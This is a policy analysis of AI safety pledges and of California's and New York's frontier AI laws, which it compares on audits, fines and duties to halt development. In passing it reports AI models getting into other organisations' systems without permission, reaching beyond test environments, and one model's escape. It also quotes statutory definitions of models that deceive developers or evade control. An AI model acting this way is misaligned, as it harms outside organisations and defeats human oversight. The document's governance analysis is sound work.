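By METR's count in December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline, eight of Seoul's 20 signatories still had not published a framework, which was the most basic part of the promise. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the summit opened, so Seoul could have prompted at most nine of the twelve published frameworks. Even so, the Seoul pledge probably did more than most of the 2023 promises, because it set a fixed deadline and required a document that anyone could look for.

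Some of the frameworks also left out elements required by the Seoul commitments, such as capability thresholds or conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind signed a commitment not to develop a model whose risks it could not contain, but its framework has never included a promise to pause.

Companies have been worst at explaining changes to their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta all loosened parts of theirs with little or no explanation, although they had promised governments that they would give their reasons.

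Anthropic's case is harder to judge. In February 2026 it dropped its general promise to pause, which is difficult to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. But it explained the decision at length, and the commitments allow companies to change their approach if they give reasons. Read generously, that permission covers even the duty to stop. The text better supports a stricter reading, under which a company may change how it measures and reduces risk but must still stop if the risk remains intolerable, because the duty would mean little if a company could cancel it by publishing an explanation. The commitments don't appoint anyone to decide between these readings.

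### Four layers of control

The third pledge followed a run of accidents. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both earlier pledges, did not sign.

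The accord has two names. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Its better-known title includes "super intelligence", which is simply Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up:

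1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
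4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord's main advance is its third layer, in which an outsider is supposed to check the company's own controls. Under the 2023 pledges, outsiders were to help test models, and at Seoul companies could decide how far to involve them.

The board committee could also matter, because executives will find it harder to quietly ignore safety staff and auditors who report directly to independent directors. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

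But none of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a duty to stop. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses a third of a model's attempts to reach outside systems, the company should repair the monitoring, and the board committee should see that it does. The company decides whether the model keeps running in the meantime. The layers also don't cover a model whose controls work perfectly and show that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring had worked, and the company would have no stated obligation to withhold the model.

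The signatories also wrote that it "may eventually make sense", in Mascellino's paraphrase, for governments to turn the measures into law, and that they were committed to the measures either way. The companies that signed in 2023 had treated their promises as a temporary step until regulation came, but the 2026 signatories presented regulation only as a possibility.

### The deadlines of December 2026

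The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published a set of deadlines after its AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
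| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

This pledge became more precise within ten weeks, whereas most pledges in this field have become vaguer over time. Under the September text, a company that had done nothing could say it was still working on what it had pledged. By New Year, anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor and look for its roadmap.

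The deadlines are for starting work, and there is none for finishing an audit. Companies must also hire auditors a month before their minimum standards have to exist, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no standards to audit against. Each company sets its own standards, so one with undemanding standards could pass easily. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually solve this problem, but they have no deadline.

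The last item became weaker when it gained a date. In September, the board committee was to oversee the whole system and make sure that problems were fixed. The dated version only requires the companies to "aim" to hold a meeting by the end of January, possibly before any auditor has reported, so a company that misses the deadline will not have broken its commitment. The wording may just reflect the difficulty of getting directors together at short notice, since the committee's wider duties still stand.

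The accord also does not make clear who counts as an independent auditor. It allows an "auditor or evaluator", which could mean an accounting firm, a security company or a research nonprofit such as METR. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's critical review of its August Risk Report but did not. Another company could agree the same terms with a more compliant reviewer and suppress embarrassing findings. A useful definition of independence would have to specify who chooses and pays the auditor, what internal models and records the auditor can see, and whether the company can stop publication.

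In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, Desai (2026) calls the lack of checks on auditors a giant loophole. Desai's company sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so it would probably gain business if the White House required auditors to hold such accreditation. The criticism is still fair, because an unvetted auditor could make weak controls look trustworthy.

### The three pledges compared

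The grades below use the same scale as the company cases. The column for the accord includes the December deadlines.

| Feature | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Middling: companies "commit", though sometimes only "generally" | Middling: "will", often softened by "as appropriate" | Middling: a joint commitment, but the first board meeting is only an aim |
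| Precision | Weak: few terms that anyone could test | Middling: a list of what a framework must contain, with thresholds left to companies | Middling: exact dates, but no common standard for the controls |
| Scope | Middling: many subjects, but only new and more powerful models | Strong: severe risks in both development and deployment, with 20 companies | Middling: training and deployment, but only six companies |
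| Verification | Weak: nobody checks compliance | Weak: public reporting, with outside involvement optional | Middling: an outside auditor, with no agreed qualifications or powers |
| Consequence | Weak: none stated | Strong: the company does not develop or deploy the model | Weak: the company fixes the problems found |
| Revisability | Middling: meant to last until regulation, but no rule for changes | Middling: changes allowed, with public reasons | Weak: companies develop the standards themselves |

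The accord does not cancel the Seoul commitments, which all six of its signatories also joined. On paper, the accord now requires a company such as OpenAI to hire an auditor, and the Seoul commitments require it to withhold an intolerably dangerous model. The two would work well together if the auditor also checked whether the company's models had crossed its Seoul thresholds. But the accord calls for auditors to assess controls, which they could do without consulting the Seoul commitments. If companies come to treat the accord as the only pledge that matters, they will have replaced their promise to withhold intolerably dangerous models with a promise to be audited.

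### Is self-policing enough?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu). At the launch, the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, and pointed to the layers of auditing and control (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

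Londono (2026) defends the accord in more measured terms in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

Speed is probably the accord's greatest advantage. If the companies meet the first deadline, all six will have outside auditors about three months after signing, and legislatures rarely act that fast. A voluntary scheme also lets companies try different kinds of audit before a government requires one by law.

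Newsweek's commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), objected to relying on morality at all, arguing that AI cannot conceive of it and that it is perhaps the last word anyone would associate with American boardrooms. This is a little unfair, since the accord is meant to bind executives, who can understand a promise even if their models can't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the signatory most in favour of slowing AI development, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

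The earlier pledges suggest how companies might treat the accord. After Seoul, most of the signatories published a framework, which was a visible task with a deadline. Fewer included a condition for halting development, and several later changed their frameworks without the explanations they had promised. If the accord follows the same pattern, the companies will probably hire their auditors on time. They will have less reason to give those auditors wide access or to publish unwelcome results, because outsiders would struggle to notice if they didn't.

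### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, the day after the White House published its deadlines, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, released another set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles on AI. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) reports that King Charles III had brought AI leaders together in Scotland that September to see whether they could agree on principles for developing AI in ways that serve human dignity and benefit society. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) describes the principles as an effort to prevent existential risks.

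The ten principles are voluntary, and reports disagree about who has accepted them. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites a BBC report that counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people from these companies and Amazon agreed the principles, but that the document has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. If Faisal is right, a company could later say that its staff had joined the discussions without committing the company to anything.

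## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

The voluntary pledges set no penalty for breaking a promise, but a statute can. California's legislature has passed two AI safety bills by Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its content.

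### The amendments to SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *California's SB-1047* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a bill that required safety determinations before training, set civil penalties and created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division.

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), in its early version of 8 April, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or with enough to match the performance of such models. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a mass-casualty weapon. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it needed tight security, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical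 harm. It also could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

The table compares that version with the bill as described in a June analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and with the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Provision | April 2024 | June 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
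| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| If the risk is unreasonable | No training and no widespread use | No commercial or public use | No release, and no use beyond training and testing |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a five-member board | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
| Criminal liability | Perjury for false certificates | Perjury for false certificates | No new crime |
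| Fines | For violations | For violations, up to 10 percent of development costs (30 percent for repeats) | Only after harm or an imminent risk, up to 10 percent of computing costs (30 percent for repeats) |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | A certificate from an accredited auditor before use, from 2028 | A yearly independent audit, from 2026 |

Wiener made several of the biggest changes in August. Calvin explains them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. One change was to require reasonable care, which is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation and already the most common standard in liability law. Calvin justifies the standard by arguing that models behave in unexpected ways, so a developer can't foresee every harm. The change made the duty easier to apply but also easier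 to meet, since a developer could take reasonable care and still be unable to assure anyone that its model was safe. The think tank Brookings expected "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment".

Removing the perjury clause probably weakened the bill less. Critics, including the startup accelerator Y Combinator, had claimed that developers could go to jail over it. But the April text already excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied with the bill's other safety rules. Existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied to the statements that replaced the certificates.

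The new limit on fines was more serious. A company that skipped its safety tests would have owed no fine until the violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public at imminent risk. The attorney general could still have sought an injunction earlier, but Calvin notes that California courts grant one only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. Waiting for harm makes much less sense for the catastrophes this bill was supposed to prevent than for ordinary product defects.

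The audit duty became stronger in most respects. At first, developers could arrange audits as they saw fit. The final bill required yearly audits under binding state rules for auditors and gave the attorney general access to unredacted reports. But it no longer required an auditor's certificate before a model went into use.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he rejected waiting for a catastrophe before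 acting, and wrote that the consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable".

Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with the bill he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test, so a small company escapes most of its duties, including the duty to have a framework, even if its model is very powerful. His objection about evidence is more consistent with his actions after the veto, when he asked a group of experts to study the subject. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group, which published its final report in June 2025.

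### How SB 53 gained and lost an audit

SB 53 was meant to put that report into practice. As it stood in early July 2025, the bill required large developers to publish a safety protocol but did not require audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, compared unaudited developers to students who grade their own exams and argued that the bill left out a key part of the experts' advice.

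Wiener agreed to add yearly independent audits from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the company's safety practices. A company could therefore have received a bad audit because its protocol was vague, even if it had followed the protocol fully.

By September the bill no longer required audits. The committee's analysis for 11 September, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists this as one of many changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

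| Provision | Versions of summer 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Detail required | A description "in specific detail" | A description of how the company "approaches" each topic |
| Capability thresholds | What the company will do if a model reaches each one | How it approaches defining thresholds and applying safeguards |
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2030 | None |
| Stolen model weights | Report any unauthorised access | Report only if someone dies or is injured |
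| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Left out of the new protections |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

The 2030 start date for audits had already addressed the best argument against them, that too few qualified auditors existed, by allowing more than four years for the market to grow. The September analysis gives no other reason specific to audits. Dropping them therefore diluted the bill, as did changing "in specific detail" to "approaches". The one gain in return was that the final law explicitly requires a company to "comply with" its framework, where the July text had said only "implement".

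### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the final text. The law applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches:

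- incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices;
- defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
- reviewing both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
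- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff carry out these processes;
- managing risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight.

The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

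A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choice. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as a critical safety incident if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Theft, even of a dangerous model's weights, counts only if it results in injury or death.

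SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers illegal conduct, so an engineer outside the safety team may have less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

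SB 53 lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for missing or non-compliant documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements or breaking its own framework. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the fines. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation involving a newly trained model would have been at least $10 million, because the bill covered such models only if their computing costs exceeded $100 million.

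### Preventing harm or keeping a promise

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon and that its safeguards often fail. SB 1047 would have barred the developer from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable, even if its own protocol allowed the release. SB 53 requires the developer to summarise the test results and follow its framework. If the framework only commits it to "consider" a delay, the developer can do that and still release the model. The legislature acknowledged this limit in SB 53's findings, writing that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

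| Feature | SB 1047, final bill | SB 53, final law |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Strong: reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Middling: firm duties to publish, report and follow a self-written framework |
| Precision | Middling: "reasonable" is open to argument, but protocols had to be checkable | Middling: exact deadlines, but no required level of detail for frameworks |
| Scope | Strong: training, internal use and release | Middling: internal use included, but only companies with high revenue have the main duties |
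| Verification | Strong: yearly audits, and unredacted reports for the attorney general | Middling: incident reports and whistleblowers, but no audits |
| Consequence | Strong: no release if the risk is unreasonable, with large fines after harm | Middling: small fines, but no need to wait for harm |
| Revisability | Middling: companies could rewrite protocols without giving reasons, but not the duty of care | Middling: companies can rewrite frameworks, but must publish a justification within 30 days |

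### The case for the narrower law

SB 53 has some advantages over SB 1047. The attorney general can seek a fine as soon as a company breaks its framework, while SB 1047 would have required harm or an imminent risk first. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place, so someone injured by a model may still be able to sue for negligence. California therefore gave up less than a comparison of the two texts suggests. It mainly lost a specific duty that the state could enforce, and the audits to check compliance.

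A duty to prevent unreasonable risk also depends on someone being able to measure the risk. Anthropic's biology tests could not show whether its models were dangerous, and a judge would have had no better tests. The expert group argued that transparency would produce the evidence needed to write better rules. It pointed to tobacco companies, whose internal research would have helped the public if they had disclosed it. It also recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. In a letter the committee quotes, Anthropic praised SB 53 for using disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill.

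The same expert report supports the final law's focus on disclosure, but not its $500 million revenue test or the removal of audits. It said that transparency "is not sufficient" without a broader system around it, and called third-party risk assessment essential. It also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build risky models too. California business groups quoted that warning when they asked for changes to SB 53.

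SB 53 is clearly an improvement on SB 1047, which was vetoed and never bound anyone. A fairer comparison is with the version of SB 53 that included audits. That version kept the disclosure approach, gave auditors time to develop and let companies choose their own safeguards. It was probably the better bill on paper, though nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed it.

### Why the law rewards vague promises

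SB 53 fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer writes that outside experts will test every new model for three weeks before release, while another writes that it will seek outside input where appropriate. Both appear to meet SB 53's requirement to describe their approach to third-party assessment. If each then releases a model after one week of outside testing, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so its lawyers will probably advise it to use vaguer wording.

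SB 1047 contained two defences against vague protocols. First, a protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. This clause remained in the bill from the April version to the final one. Second, a court could consider whether a protocol was worse than those of comparable developers, so a vague protocol could have counted against the company that wrote it. The summer versions of SB 53 required specific detail, and the planned auditors would have judged a protocol's clarity. SB 53 as enacted has none of these protections.

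The law gives companies a limited incentive to be vague, because a $1 million fine is small for them and customers or foreign regulators may demand more detail. xAI's emergency plan was already vague in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, with "may" written into each step. The law also makes promises harder to withdraw quietly, because a company must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. This was part of Anthropic's case for the law, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) quotes the company's view that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". But this protection works best for specific promises, and the law sets no standard for a good justification.

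### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a document for SB 53, separate from their main safety policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it covers cyberattacks, biological threats, nuclear risks and loss of control. Two months later, Anthropic dropped nuclear risks and cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This left the legal document broader than the voluntary policy in those areas, probably because SB 53 defines the risks that a framework must address.

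SB 53 requires Anthropic to justify material changes to the framework it publishes under the law, but this requirement doesn't cover promises that appear only in its separate Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and explained why at length, but another company with two such documents could withdraw a voluntary promise without explanation.

OpenAI's case shows more clearly what a legal document can leave out. OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The company designates it as its framework under the law and says it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework continues to describe practices that go beyond those requirements.

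The legal document keeps some of the same thresholds. Its top tier for cyberattacks, for instance, closely matches the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. But it attaches much less to them:

- The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The legal document has no explicit halt. It says OpenAI won't deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable, and that it may approve further development if they are acceptable.
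- The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of some models. The legal document covers internal use only "in some cases" and doesn't repeat this requirement.
- The Preparedness Framework has a threshold for AI research based on how much a model speeds up progress. The legal document mentions self-improvement as part of loss of control, but has no such measure.

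Elsewhere, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it "may" seek outside expertise. The legal document also has no competitor clause, though that omission is not a loss. It adds a promise to publish a change log with reasons for material updates, which SB 53 requires in substance.

This is what one would expect if the law rewarded vague promises, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to avoid liability. The document also has to satisfy the European Union's code of practice, and OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework uses different definitions of risk and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. Keeping the two documents separate may even protect the voluntary policy, since OpenAI might have weakened it if every sentence could lead to a fine. But the separation also makes OpenAI's strictest promises the hardest to enforce. For example, critics raised the dispute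 over GPT-5.3-Codex under SB 53, but the clause behind it does not appear in the document that OpenAI now designates for the law.

SB 53 can still apply to a promise made outside the legal document, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If OpenAI claimed to have safeguards that it knew it lacked, the attorney general could sue. But a company that sincerely promises to do something and later changes its mind hasn't necessarily made a false statement, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

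### Who can enforce it

Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. Critics can publicise a suspected breach, and an employee can sue over retaliation, but neither can make the state bring a case. The public will also learn little about the law's first year from official reports, because the first annual summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports aren't due until 2027 and will be anonymised.

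xAI's revision of June 2026 would make a good test case. The company removed both numerical limits from the framework it had written for SB 53, without explaining why in the new version. That looks like a material modification, so the law appears to have required a published justification within 30 days. But SB 53 doesn't define "material", and xAI could argue that its new risk tiers do the same job. Settling the question would take a lawsuit from the attorney general, over a fine of at most $1 million per violation.

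## New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar central rule. The rule would have barred the largest AI developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature replace nearly all of its text. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 doesn't contain the rule.

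The table follows the bill through four texts. Journalists learned of the third, Hochul's proposed rewrite or "redline", from people who had read it.

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Redline, December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release | No release | No ban | No ban |
| Safety document | A "protocol" that outsiders can check | A "protocol" | A "framework" on the company's approach | A "framework" that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" risks |
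| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | As in the redline |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None reported | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some advisers | None | None reported | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
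| Maximum fine (first, repeat) | 5 and 15 percent of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million | $1 million and $3 million |

### What the legislature cut first

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced it with a memo saying that AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the bill no longer included the third-party review or the employee protections when it reached the governor.

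Bores defended removing the whistleblower protections by saying that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct. Any employment lawyer can check that claim, so this cut is closer to a correction than the other cuts are. But "most" leaves room for a gap, which might include the unpaid advisers and corporate officers whom the original section covered. MultiState gives no reason for the removal of the audits. The introduced bill had required them as soon as the law took effect, which was probably too early because the AI auditing profession barely existed. The legislature could instead have delayed the audits, as California's legislature had planned to delay its own until 2030.

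A smaller edit also weakened the bill. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version introduced, required a protocol to state its requirements in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. SB 1047 had used the same words. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed, instead requires the protocol to enable the developer or a third party "to comply with the requirements of this article". This wording is circular and no longer prevents a company from writing a protocol so vague that it can't be violated.

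The legislature also replaced percentage fines with fixed ones. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing for its frontier models, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million. Hochul later cut it to $1 million.

### How chapter amendments work

New York's governor can propose changes to a bill that the legislature has already passed. If the sponsors and legislative leaders agree, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes a second one, known as a chapter amendment, to make the changes. MultiState notes that chapter amendments range from technical adjustments to "significant dilutions".

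The timetable favoured the governor. Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June, but it formally reached Hochul only in December, and it would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year, as Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The sponsors therefore had days to choose between accepting her terms and possibly getting no law.

The second bill, A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate, followed in January. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it passed its second chamber on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The law firm Alston & Bird put the original act's effective date at 19 March, so its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases seems to have been in force, on paper, for the eight days before Hochul signed the second bill.

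It is also hard to trace who weakened what because two laws have the same name. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an otherwise careful comparison by a law firm, lists the audits and whistleblower section among the March amendment's removals, but the legislature had already dropped both by June 2025.

### What the sponsors won back

Hochul's redline crossed out the whole bill and substituted SB 53 almost word for word, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. One of Lapowsky's sources described the message to the sponsors as "Take it or leave it." They negotiated anyway, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the result as California's law with a handful of additions:

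- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, counting from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. California allows 15 days.
- A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk, where California asks how it "approaches" them.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law, can write regulations, and charges developers for its costs.
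- Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

Large developers must also register with the office and disclose who owns them.

Gluck (2026) observes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the change of verb may make no practical difference. The phrase "in detail" is more useful, because California's legislature had removed similar words from SB 53. The power to write regulations could matter most. If the office specifies how much detail a framework needs, companies will find it harder to avoid fines by making vague promises. The office may also consider new reporting requirements, but it probably couldn't restore the ban on dangerous releases, because its power is to implement the act.

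Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". The claim is defensible if the comparison is with SB 53, except that New York lacks California's protections specifically for AI whistleblowers.

### Faster reports of fewer incidents

The New York State Assembly's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but applies it to a much shorter list. Under the June text, a company had to report the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, theft of the weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury.

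If criminals stole a model that could help them make a biological weapon, the June bill would have required a report within three days. The amended law requires no report until the theft has hurt someone, when a warning is of little use. The separate 24-hour rule for imminent dangers doesn't require an earlier report, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

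As in California, an incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. The amended law may therefore cover some escapes like that of the OpenAI research model in July 2026, but only if the model used deception. The June text would probably have covered such an escape with or without deception.

All frontier developers must report incidents, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from large ones. A start-up with little revenue that had spent $300 million training a powerful model would have had the full set of duties under the June bill. The amended law gives it only a few, and the attorney general cannot seek penalties if it ignores them.

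The June bill also covered some models made by distilling larger ones. Its supporters wanted to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek. The amended law drops that provision, so it covers a distilled model only if the model's own training passes the computing threshold.

### The governor's reasons

Governor Hochul wrote in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). The Reason Foundation had similarly objected in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk".

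The criticism that the ban was vague has some force, because the bill didn't say how likely critical harm had to be. It only defined the harm itself, as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from certain causes. Hochul could have asked for a definition of the likelihood or for guidance from the new office, but she removed the ban instead. Vagueness also doesn't explain why the fines fell by 90 percent, or why a company's revenue should determine whether its model is dangerous enough to regulate.

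Her other reason was consistency. She said the law created "a unified benchmark" with California while the federal government failed to act (Andrews). Companies save work if both states require the same documents, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final law partly because two large states now had similar rules. But a developer could have published one framework for both states and also obeyed a New York ban on dangerous releases. Hochul also accepted a different reporting deadline from California's and higher fines for repeat violations, so she didn't treat uniformity as essential.

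Neither reason shows that the ban or the higher fines were mistaken. By the definitions used here, removing them was dilution.

### Objections and lobbying

Opponents warned that a patchwork of state rules would slow American progress and help China win the AI race. The most vocal was Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It ran an advertisement against Bores, a candidate for Congress, the same week news of the redline broke. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year, according to Lapowsky.

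The journalist Dayen reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade association Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. But Bores had also held one, which raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations have no effect on government decisions.

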